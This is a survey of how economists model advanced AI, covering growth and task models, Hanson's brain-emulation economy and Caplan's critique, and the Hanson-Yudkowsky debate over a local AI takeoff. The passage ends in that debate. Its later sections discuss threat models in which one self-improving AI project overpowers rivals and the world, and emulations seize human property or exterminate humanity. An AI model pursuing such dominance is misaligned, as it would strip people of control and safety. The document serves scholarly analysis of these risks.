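# How economists and social scientists model the arrival of advanced AI

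## Scenarios, forecasts and the growth theory behind them

Since the 1990s, economists and other social scientists have studied what would happen to output, wages, ownership and human survival if advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do most or all of the work that people do now. They use growth models, labour-market models, surveys of experts and planning exercises. Much of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task a human can do, though some authors count only cognitive tasks and so leave out physical work such as plumbing. A broader term, transformative AI, covers any AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

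Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude. Better data would close only part of that gap. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), the spread among growth economists comes from their assumptions about how many tasks machines can take over, how much those tasks depend on others, how quickly firms adopt AI and reorganise, and whether innovation speeds up.

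### Scenarios, forecasts and conditional forecasts

A scenario describes what would follow if certain assumptions held. Its author claims that the results follow from the assumptions but makes no claim about how likely the assumptions are. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if a given scenario comes true.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the general public, contains a scenario, forecasts and a conditional forecast. In its "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and robots can do nearly all household and industrial jobs faster than people. The average economist gave that scenario a 14 percent chance, which is a forecast about the technology. The median respondent in every group expected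 American output to grow by 2.5 percent a year, which is a forecast about the economy. Experts put growth at around 4 percent if the rapid scenario came true. Only this last figure is a conditional forecast, and quoting it without the condition misreports it.

A single average forecast can hide the outcomes a government needs to plan for. If a forecaster sees a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth and a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth, her average is 4.8 percent, and a treasury that planned for it would be wrong either way. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023) argued that a government unsure how far AI will go should test its taxes and safety net against several futures, much as an investor unsure which asset will do well holds a portfolio. His three scenarios ranged from business as usual to AGI within five years, and he gave each a probability above 10 percent.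 Scenarios can also be used without probabilities. Korinek and his co-authors gave none in the 2026 paper, where they write that their scenarios "are not predictions".

The other reason for working this way is the lack of precedent. Forecasters normally start from a record of similar cases, but there is none for machines that can do most human work. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a long review of the growth models, described what analysts use instead. Some add up the foreseeable uses of AI industry by industry, or reason from what firms spend on AI research. This approach can go badly wrong when a technology has large side effects. For example, the cost of the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to the importance of the atomic bomb. Others compare AI with computers or broadband, but a comparison with broadband assumes that AI will be about as important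 as broadband, which is the point in dispute. The nearest large case is the Industrial Revolution, and one case is not enough to establish a base rate.

Scenarios are still no safer than forecasts. We can eventually check a forecast against what happened, but we can't do this for a scenario whose assumptions never come true. A false premise can therefore survive for decades in a model whose algebra is correct. Critics of a scenario have to examine its premises, so the discussion below covers them at length.

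### From Simon and Good to the NBER volume

Trammell and Korinek begin their history with Herbert Simon, the American economist and AI pioneer who, they say, predicted in 1960 that AI would soon replace all human labour. They call this a failed prediction and connect it with the caution of later economists, most of whom have focused on AI's more immediate and moderate effects.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, proposed a mechanism in a 1965 essay (a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, dates it to 1966). He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work "could design even better machines". Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good did not model an economy. He left open how long each round would take and what it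 would need besides intelligence, and growth theorists later tried to fill these gaps.

Economists were late to study advanced AI. Trammell and Korinek note that a 2013 overview of singularity models consisted mostly of work with no link to standard economics. In 2019 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of research economists, published a volume on AI that dealt chiefly with narrow systems built for particular tasks. Its successor, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), grew out of a conference at Stanford in September 2025. In their introduction, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked each contributor to assume that something like "a country of geniuses in a data center" exists, and to work out what it would mean for the contributor's own specialism. The phrase refers to millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in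 virtually every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster. This assumption is close to the full automation that Simon had predicted. The sixteen papers cover subjects from taxation and market power to how much is worth spending to reduce the risk of extinction.

### Normal growth and its parts

Two percent a year, a rate at which output doubles in about 35 years, is a fair benchmark for normal growth in rich countries. In the shorter NBER version of their review, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put the growth of labour-augmenting technology, which makes each worker more productive, at roughly 2 percent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters' usual baselines for total American output are 2.0 percent over the medium run and 1.7 percent over the long run. Total output also rises with population, but the figures are close enough to use one benchmark for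 both measures.

The labour share has been nearly as steady. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, define it as the fraction of economic output that goes to labour; the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. Workers have historically received about two thirds. Economists call the steady growth rate and the steady labour share the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who set them out in 1957, and growth theory developed around explaining them. But growth was near zero before the Industrial Revolution, and Trammell and Korinek see no reason to insist that it cannot accelerate again.

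Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists measure its growth as what remains of output growth after they subtract the contributions of extra labour and capital. The 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues gives these figures for the American economy without AI: a labour share of 60 percent, a labour force growing at 0.33 percent a year, and output and capital both growing at 2 percent a year. Labour then contributes 0.6 × 0.33, or about 0.2 percentage points of growth, and capital contributes 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 points. The remaining 1.0 point is TFP growth.

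In the standard account, accumulating machines doesn't keep speeding up growth, because each extra machine adds less once every worker has enough of them. Korinek's research summary, which shares the title *The Economics of Transformative AI* with the NBER volume, describes how the bottleneck has changed. Land was the scarce input before industrialization. Labour has been since, and its scarcity pushed wages up as capital and technology grew. AI that could stand in for workers would remove that bottleneck, with very different consequences for output and for pay.

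### Output as a bundle of tasks

Economists model how far machines replace workers by dividing production into tasks, such as checking a contract for errors or driving a van. Either labour or capital can perform a task, and in a competitive market the cheaper one does. If a lawyer's review of a contract costs $400 and a machine's costs $300, the machine does it. Automation is the shift of tasks from labour to capital, and it can happen because machines improve or because wages rise.

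Total output then depends on how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, written ε. When the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers increase the relative quantity they use by ε percent. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because a spare left shoe is worth nothing. Above 1, economists call the inputs gross substitutes, and below 1 gross complements. With two equally weighted tasks in quantities X₁ and X₂, the usual formula for output is

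Y = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε.

An elasticity of 0.5 gives ρ = −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (½/X₁ + ½/X₂).

With one unit of each task, output is 1. If machines make the first task ten times as abundant while the second stays the same, output rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. If the first task becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero and output reaches its maximum of 1/0.5, or 2. The second task has become a bottleneck, or weak link. In a competitive market, its share of spending rises from half to 91 percent in the tenfold case, so the people who perform it gain more from the abundance than the owners of the machines do.

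Everything hangs on the elasticity, as the same calculation for other values shows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when one task is ten times as abundant | Output when that task is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | no limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | no limit |

The example holds the supply of the second task fixed, but real economies have some room to expand it. Suppose the first task used to occupy half the workforce. Once machines do it, those workers can move to the second task and double its supply, which raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. Trammell and Korinek argue that past automation made each worker more valuable in this way, by concentrating labour on the tasks that still needed people. For any given list of automated tasks, however, the gain still stops at a ceiling.

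Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5, a value that goes back to a study of three broad occupational groups. They acknowledge estimates on both sides of 1, and the difference matters because there is a ceiling only if the elasticity is below 1. The estimates also come from economies in which machines did a limited set of jobs, and nobody has been able to observe whether they would hold for AI that could do nearly everything.

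### The production of ideas

Tasks explain the level of output at a given state of technology. For technology itself, most of this literature uses an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

new ideas per year = θ × B^φ × R^λ

B is the stock of ideas already found, which in practice means the level of technology. R is research input, originally the number of researchers. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent λ is usually 1 or less, because laboratories often pursue the same discovery, so doubling the researchers may not double the results.

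The important exponent, φ, describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. Past ideas can help, as calculus helped physics, but they can also make the search harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones to their successors. Economists call this second effect "fishing out". If φ is between 0 and 1, past ideas help, but by less and less. If φ is negative, fishing out dominates. In both cases, the growth rate of technology (new ideas divided by B) falls over time unless research input keeps rising.

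History suggests that sustaining technological growth takes more research as technology advances. The number of researchers has grown enormously, while productivity growth has stayed flat or declined. In the most extensive study that Trammell and Korinek cite, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimate φ at −2.1. If λ is 1, research input must then increase between eight and nine times with each doubling of technology to keep technology growing at the same rate.

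Models with φ below 1 carry the name semi-endogenous growth. Research drives technology inside the model, but long-run growth depends on something outside it, the growth of the population that supplies researchers:

long-run growth of technology = λ/(1 − φ) × growth of research input

The Bloom estimates put the fraction at about one third, so growth of 2 percent a year would need research input to grow by 6 percent a year. Rich countries have expanded research quickly partly by moving a larger share of their people into it, and that share cannot keep rising forever.

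If machines do the research, R depends on capital instead of births. New ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines search for more ideas. This extends Good's loop to an economy and adds a constraint he left out, that each round of ideas is harder to find than the last. Using the one-third estimate, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research alone, while production still needs people, would raise long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to a half. That is a modest gain, although a burst of faster growth could come first. Under other assumptions, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* that feedback between research fields, and from output back to research budgets, can overcome the diminishing returns.

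### Takeoff, explosive growth and singularity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a limited economic effect to far exceeding human capability. A fast takeoff might last months and a slow one decades. The term refers to what AI can do. Economic output may lag well behind because diffusion (the spread of actual use) also takes time.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews the arguments for and against explosive growth, uses the term for economic output growing an order of magnitude faster than it does today. Many authors set the threshold at 30 percent a year. At that rate, output doubles in under three years and rises almost fourteenfold in a decade, compared with a rise of about a fifth over a decade at 2 percent.

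A singularity, in growth theory, is more extreme still, because output becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth at a constant 30 percent never produces one. The growth rate itself has to rise, and fast enough. Take the ideas equation with φ = 2 and research input fixed, so that the growth rate rises in proportion to the level of technology. If technology first doubles in one year, it doubles again in half a year, then in a quarter, and so on. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 2, so modelled technology becomes infinite at the end of the second year.

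Some economists also use "singularity" for growth that accelerates without limit while output stays finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek call this a Type I growth explosion, and they call infinite output in finite time a Type II. They add that physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. A real economy could follow such a curve only until land, energy or some other input that the model omits became scarce.

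## An economy of brain emulations: Robin Hanson's scenario

One way to make a machine that can do human work is to copy a human brain without first learning how it thinks. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years in AI research, has studied the economics of this idea since the 1990s. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared the process to porting software, because a programmer who knows the language a program is written in can rewrite the program for a new computer without understanding it as a whole. He called the copied brain an upload. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he calls it a brain emulation, or em, meaning a computer model of a particular person's scanned brain that behaves as that person would.

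### Premises and method

Making an em requires three technologies. Scanners must record where each part of each neuron is, what type it is and what it connects to. Cell models must describe how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. And computers must be cheap enough to run all these models together. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson expected computers and scanners to be ready within a few decades if trends continued, but thought the cell models might take longer. By then, the Blue Brain project in Lausanne had modelled about 10,000 neurons of a rat's cortex and a Stockholm group had simulated 8 million neurons, far short of the tens of billions in a human brain.

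The order in which the technologies arrive affects how abrupt the change is. If computers come last, people can watch prices fall and prepare. If cell models come last, Hanson expects few people to anticipate the transition and a small number of groups to dominate it, because the hardware will already be cheap when the missing discovery is made. In 1994 he had used similar reasoning to argue against delaying uploading. Computers would keep getting cheaper during the delay, so the first uploads would start with a larger advantage over everyone who came later.

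In the book, Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and then applies standard results from economics, physics and other sciences to one part of life after another. Where a value is uncertain, he picks either the most likely one or one that keeps the analysis simple, and he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Most of the book is therefore a scenario, but he also forecasts that ems will probably bring about the next economic era, some time in the next century or so.

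### Why copying drives wages down

Labour stays scarce today partly because raising and training a worker takes about two decades, so high pay can't quickly increase the supply of workers. Making an em takes only as long as making its hardware, and the em can start work at once with all the skills of the original.

Hanson illustrates the consequence with an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She will keep her possessions, her spouse and her job, and the copy will start from nothing. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which means its wages must cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, an investor can lend the copy the price of its new brain and body and collect repayments from its wages.

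Suppose, with invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and an em lawyer needs $10,000 a year for hardware, power and loan repayments. After these expenses, each copy has $90,000 a year to divide with her lender, so making another is profitable. But every copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes down their pay. Copying stays profitable until pay falls close to $10,000, which wouldn't cover a human lawyer's ordinary rent and groceries.

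This outcome would hold even if most uploads refused to take part. A few willing ones would be enough, provided there were too many of them to agree to keep pay high, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could end up as copies of one person. The same would happen in other trades, because an investor who can finance a brain can also finance its training. In economists' terms, copying makes the supply of labour almost perfectly elastic, meaning that any amount of it is available at a wage just above the cost of running a worker.

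The minimum itself also falls. Few people today would accept a bare subsistence wage, but lenders will look for the few who would, since they're the most likely to repay. Their copies multiply, and within a few rounds of copying their values dominate. Hanson describes this as the return of Darwinian evolution to human affairs. Selection favours whoever earns the highest long-run return on new copies, skills and rest, because lineages that copy recklessly go broke. In *The Age of Em*, he estimates that once a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available, almost all wages are within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its utilities.

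### The growth model behind the argument

The formal version doesn't need brain emulation. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), took a standard growth model and added machines that can fill a human's job:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output and A the general level of technology. L is labour, which adds machine workers to human ones. M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital. At first, machine workers cost too much for anyone to buy them. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. As computer prices fall, investors reach a point where a machine worker earns them as much as an ordinary computer does. From then on, competition ties the wage to the price of a computer:

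wage = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of a computer

If both rates are steady, wages fall exactly as fast as computer prices. In his example these halve every two years, and wages halve with them. (Pascual Restrepo later tied wages to the cost of computing in a different model, which comes up below with other work on wages.)

Output meanwhile speeds up. Its steady growth rate in this model is

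(a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology, h the growth of the human population and p the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology growing at 1 percent a year and population at 1.5 percent. Halving every two years makes p about 0.347, so before machine workers arrive growth is

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.043, or 4.3 percent a year.

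Once machines supply the labour, the weight of 0.25 moves from slow-growing human population to fast-improving computers, and growth becomes

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.45, or 45 percent a year.

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The number of workers grows by about 80 percent a year, which is the growth rate of output plus the rate at which wages fall, so consumption per worker drops even as total consumption grows rapidly.

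Human wages avoid falling in this model only if people place a special value on being served by other people. If this preference keeps the weight of human labour at 0.05, output doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it.

The switch to machines need not be instantaneous. In one version of his model, Hanson ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers, and assumes the advantage is three times as great three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If output per person grew by 22 percent a year, machines could then go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years. His equations imply that human wages would fall by about a quarter over the four years, while output per person more than doubled.

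The paper also cites a projection of historical trends. In its median estimate, the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. Hanson warned of large uncertainties, and that date has passed without such a change.

### What people would live on

When wages fall below the cost of keeping a human alive, people depend on what they own. In 1994 Hanson wrote that almost everyone could still gain, provided that most people held a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads. The rising value of those assets would then more than make up for lost pay. In the 2008 article he expects owners of land and of businesses that supply machines to see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy, and he thinks a small part of that wealth would let humans live comfortably.

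Someone whose only asset is the ability to work gets nothing from this. Hanson suggested that people might sell fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, and that governments could tax uploads and compensate the losers. He doubted that politicians would manage it well, since they have often failed to find such bargains before. He also noted that, if each copy counts as a person, the tax would oddly take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

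Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income in the em economy, but ems would earn nearly all of those wages. The labour share, as economists now measure it, would therefore look healthy while human workers earned almost nothing.

### Clans, speeds and cities

Hanson calls all the copies of one original person a clan. He expects most wages to go to about a thousand clans, each known by a single name, such as "John". Members trust one another more than relatives or identical twins do now, so clans borrow money, accept legal liability and bargain over pay as units. Short-lived copies called "spurs" do much of the work. They start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when it finishes. Hanson expects most ems to see a spur's end as losing some memories, not as a death. Copies of people who couldn't see it that way would be at a disadvantage.

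Ems can run at many speeds, and their cost is proportional to speed over a wide range. A typical working em runs a thousand times as fast as a human. Each hour, it does a thousand hours of thinking and costs a thousand times as much as an em running at human speed. Speed therefore doesn't make labour cheaper, and Hanson attributes little economic growth to it. But it does affect where ems live. If a person takes about a tenth of a second to react, an em at this speed takes a tenth of a millisecond, during which light travels 30 kilometres, or 15 kilometres each way. Two ems can talk without noticeable delay only if they're within about 15 kilometres of each other, so ems concentrate in a few very dense cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the volume.

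Ems retire when their minds have grown too inflexible to compete, after perhaps a few centuries of experience. For an em running a thousand times faster than a human, two centuries pass in about ten weeks of calendar time. Retired ems can live on at a much slower speed for very little money, though they depend on the stability of a civilisation that changes very quickly around them. Individual wages are more equal than today because competition removes most premiums for skill, but speeds, lifespans and clan sizes are much less equal. The whole era lasts only a year or two of calendar time.

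### How fast the economy would grow

For his calculations in the book, Hanson assumes an em economy that doubles every month, which multiplies output about 4,000 times in a year. This is much faster than the 18-month doubling in his 2001 model. He bases the monthly figure on an argument about factories and an argument from history.

If factories can produce workers as well as machines, a shortage of workers no longer limits how much extra machines add to output, and the economy can grow as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. The economist Bryan Caplan, a persistent critic of the book, quotes its main example of this in a post on Econlib (2016). Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Caplan objects that hundreds of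 bottlenecks slow real growth, such as zoning, natural resources and any crucial task that ems do badly. His objection seems right for this example, since these printers don't make computer chips, which an em economy would need more than almost anything else.

Hanson bases his argument from history on estimates of world output, which for the distant past come mainly from population estimates. He divides this record into eras of steady growth, each much faster than the one before.

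| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | about 3 weeks to 3 months | 60 to 250 times |

The last row divides 15 years by 250 and by 60. Hanson gives "a week to a month", which is close to the result of using a shorter industrial doubling time of 6.3 years. That figure comes from the statistical work behind the argument, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), which fits two kinds of curve to 54 estimates of world output reaching back two million years. The first adds several exponential curves. The second combines them with the constant-elasticity formula that growth theorists use for tasks, so the transition between eras can be abrupt or slow. Hanson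 prefers the second, in which the industrial transition is still under way and the economy is approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years. It implies that output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next era.

The simple sum of curves fits history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, but the next doubling time it implies ranges from under three weeks to four years. The paper also tests what each version would have predicted from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the twentieth century. The simple sum would have predicted 35-fold growth and Hanson's preferred version only 22-fold, mainly because his version put the industrial transition forty years too late. Its estimate of the eventual doubling time under industry changed much less, and was 6.4 years using the earlier data.

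There have been only two transitions, and two ratios provide very little evidence about the range in which a third might lie. More careful fitting can't do much about this shortage of cases. The evidence for foraging is also thin, since only two of the 54 estimates are for dates before 10,000 BC. Hanson found that the main alternative to separate eras, a smooth curve of ever-accelerating growth, fitted much worse, with an average error of 10 percent and infinite output in 2004. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should rely on the very long record of acceleration or on the recent decades of steady or slowing growth.

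Hanson has sometimes been cautious about this evidence. In the abstract of a December 2000 version of the paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster era. He also said on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the published opening of the 2008 article was bolder than his draft. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. He puts the prior probability of monthly doubling near zero and considers Hanson's arguments far too weak to raise it. Hanson had replied to this kind of doubt in the 2000 paper, where he argued that a forecast of the farming or industrial economy would have sounded just as fantastic to people living before it. That is a fair reply to incredulity, but it isn't evidence for a particular growth rate. The wage argument doesn't depend on a particular rate, since wages also collapse in the 2001 model, where output takes 18 months to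 double.

### Caplan's critique

One of the ten criticisms in Caplan's first post was that Hanson exaggerates how much people have changed over history. In *Caplan on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson dismissed this as a tiny point on which little else in the book depends. Their dispute about which people investors would copy was more serious, because much of the book depends on it. Hanson often reasons that ems will behave as humans do in the same situation, since they are copies of humans. Caplan points out that they would be copies of a tiny, hand-picked group. He argues that employers would choose humble workaholics who want little for themselves, so ems would resemble robots more than typical people. In another Econlib post (2016), he says that no standard academic theory covers this choice. He thinks that if he is right about it, at least 90 percent of the book's details are wrong.

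Caplan also expects ems to be slaves, because neither most people nor the law would regard them as human. In a post on his blog, Bet On It, he argues that, morality and law aside, an employer's only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that he can't tell how much they're capable of. With ems, he could find out by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives and requiring every later copy to match their output.

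Hanson looked for support for this in research on slavery and personality. In *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias, he reports that docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, which makes people less productive in most jobs today. It also correlates with agreeableness, which raises productivity, and with lower openness, whose effect depends on the job. In his book, he adds that low wages remove most of the profit from owning ems, since an owner can take only what an em earns beyond the cost of running it.

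Neither reply settles the matter, because the personality research describes people who can resign, unlike the workers Caplan has in mind, and a wage of up to four times running costs would leave an owner plenty to take. Hanson had also conceded much of the point in 2008, when he wrote that if docile minds proved the most productive, the robot world might consist of trillions of copies of a few very docile people. Caplan's argument has a gap too, because a worker selected for obedience may be poor at research or management, where judgement matters more than effort. Hanson had already allowed in the 1994 essay that a large family of copies might do badly in creative trades, and Caplan's *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, raises a similar doubt about innovation.

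Caplan complains that the book neglects biological humans. In a summary on Econlib, he estimates that they get about 2 percent of it, although most readers will think of them, not ems, as their descendants. In a 2016 Econlib rejoinder, Caplan quotes Hanson's reply that this is a complaint about language and emphasis. Caplan adds that "marginalized" is a strange word for people who would be rich and own most of the assets. Hanson's abstracts are less reassuring, since they describe total human wealth rising fast while the human share of wealth falls.

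It is less clear whether people would keep that wealth. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, whom we don't kill for their savings, partly because doing so would endanger the laws and markets that everyone else relies on, and partly because we have personal ties to them. Caplan replies that ems live through thousands of years in one human year. He calculates that if each em generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the risk per human year would be about 40 percent. That takes about a hundred generations. At Hanson's typical speed, a human year holds a thousand em years, or some forty generations of 25 years, which lowers the risk to 18 percent. Both figures depend on each generation deciding independently, but a long-standing respect for property might strengthen or weaken over time. After a public debate in 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson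 himself saw a 30 percent chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant "at most" 30 percent.

Caplan doesn't expect this to happen, because he expects the ems to be docile. So the stronger one of his two objections is, the weaker the other becomes. If ems are robot-like, humans are safe but much of Hanson's social detail is wrong. If they're as human as Hanson supposes, the detail is more credible but people have more to fear.

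### Copyable workers without scanned brains

The scenario also assumes that ems arrive before other AI can do most human work. Hanson based this partly on AI researchers' own estimates. In a talk about the book, he said that researchers with at least twenty years in the field typically thought it had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability in that time. At that pace, reaching human level would take two to four centuries, so the book assumes other AI is less than halfway there when ems appear. That now looks like a serious misjudgement, because AI built as ordinary software has advanced much faster since 2016. If it reaches human level first, employers may never badly need ems.

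Much of the economics would still hold if the workers were ordinary software instead of brain emulations. The 2001 model covers any machine that can take a worker's place, so its results on wages, growth and ownership apply to software too. Training one worker intensively and copying the result would also still be an advantage. The wage argument becomes simpler, because a program has a running cost but no minimum standard of living, so nobody has to find a person willing to live on very little. The program's owner may still charge more than the running cost for a time, to recover the cost of training or because there are few rivals. Hanson expected the same of trained uploads.

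Hanson's picture of em society depends much more on ems being scanned brains. Clans, retirement, religion and attitudes to death all come from human psychology, as does the hope that friendship and shared institutions would protect people from violence. The speed of displacement also depends partly on ems being copies of people. In 2008 Hanson pictured human jobs as high ground above a rising sea of machine ability. An em has roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a person, so once ems are cheap the sea covers a wide range of jobs almost at once. Software can be excellent at one task and hopeless at the next, so humans keep some jobs for longer and the tasks left to them can hold back growth. Physical work could be one of the areas where humans keep their jobs longer, whether the machines are ems or software. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson predicts that janitors' jobs would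 be safe for longer than programmers' because early uploads would lack good bodies.

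## One runaway system or many: the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson expects copied workers to make the economy grow extremely fast, but he thinks that growth will spread widely, as it did with farming and industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thinks a single AI project could outgrow everyone else. They argued about this in late 2008 on the blog they then shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for a sudden, very large increase in an AI's abilities as it improves itself.

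A takeoff can be very fast whether it is local, with one project becoming more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or economy-wide, with many projects improving together and none getting far ahead.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open how much each round of improvement would add. Yudkowsky (2013) makes this the central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the fuller statement of his side. An AI could invest its intelligence in better algorithms or more computing power, and the result would depend on how large the return is and how soon the AI can reinvest it.

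He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Engineers describe a reactor by a number k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

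If the equivalent of k for AI is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the process eventually stops. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. Yudkowsky himself expects a value far above 1, with very short delays between improvements. He notes that an investment returning 0.1 percent an hour is better than one returning a hundredfold in a year, because the hourly return compounds to about 6,300 times the original stake over the year. On this reasoning, an AI would rewrite its software or rent computers before it built chip factories.

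In the debate, Yudkowsky gave a simple mathematical version using Moore's Law, the tendency of computing power to double about every eighteen months. The engineers behind that trend thought at a constant speed. Suppose instead that they ran on the chips they designed. If y is the total thinking time they have had and t is calendar time, then in suitable units

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

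Thinking time becomes infinite when t reaches the constant C, as in the growth theorists' singularity. A bottleneck would still delay these engineers, but if they ran 64 times as fast as people, they would get through ten years of stalled research in about eight weeks.

Yudkowsky offered this model as an illustration, not a forecast, and he acknowledged that if returns diminish enough, feeding progress back into itself makes it slower. Hanson objected that the model leaves out the usual elements of even the simplest growth models. The model also assumes that robots and sensors speed up along with the chips, so experiments never delay the engineers.

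### The evidence from human evolution

Economists' estimates suggest that ideas get harder to find, which is evidence against large returns to self-improvement. Yudkowsky answers that those estimates are based on research by people who could not use their discoveries to improve their own brains. He looks instead at how natural selection produced human brains.

In Yudkowsky's example, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. Later improvements could still have been harder if stronger selection for intelligence put more effort into them. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably did become stronger, but he thinks population genetics limits how far this can explain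 the record.

A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s probability of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations, while one with a 0.3 percent advantage has a 0.6 percent chance and needs about 8,750. If each improvement had brought a much smaller benefit than the last, the evolution of intelligence would have nearly stopped.

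This is decent evidence against a steep rise in difficulty on the way to human intelligence. But the formula concerns reproductive success, and a slightly cleverer hominid might have won many more mates without being much better at solving problems. Yudkowsky concedes that sexual selection could have had this effect. The record also ends with humans, so we can't use it to judge how hard the next steps are. Yudkowsky sees no reason for the difficulty to jump just above the human level, and notes that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. That suggests room for improvement, but we can't infer from it how quickly an AI could make use of that room.

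### Why a small lead could be decisive

High returns don't by themselves make a takeoff local. Yudkowsky argues that knowledge compounds but also crosses borders, which keeps the leading country from moving further and further ahead. China was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at 3 percent because China could easily import what others had already learned. Chimpanzees couldn't catch up with early humans this way because useful genes could not pass between the species.

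AI projects would resemble the two species if they were few, kept their research secret, and had designs so different that an improvement to one was useless to another. A project a week ahead of its nearest rival might then complete the steepest part of its growth within that week. By the time the rival reached the same stage, the leader could shut the rival down.

Yudkowsky also thinks the rest of the world is weaker competition than it looks. Most people aren't scientists, and few scientists work on any given problem. Those few duplicate one another's work and lose time to bureaucracy. For these reasons, he suspects a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to a problem.

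Yudkowsky wrote in the debate that a takeoff lasting two years would still support his argument, and he did not insist on one of days or weeks. Hanson pointed out that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but has been done before.

### Hanson's case for many small innovations

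Hanson began the exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to use its tools to improve those same tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

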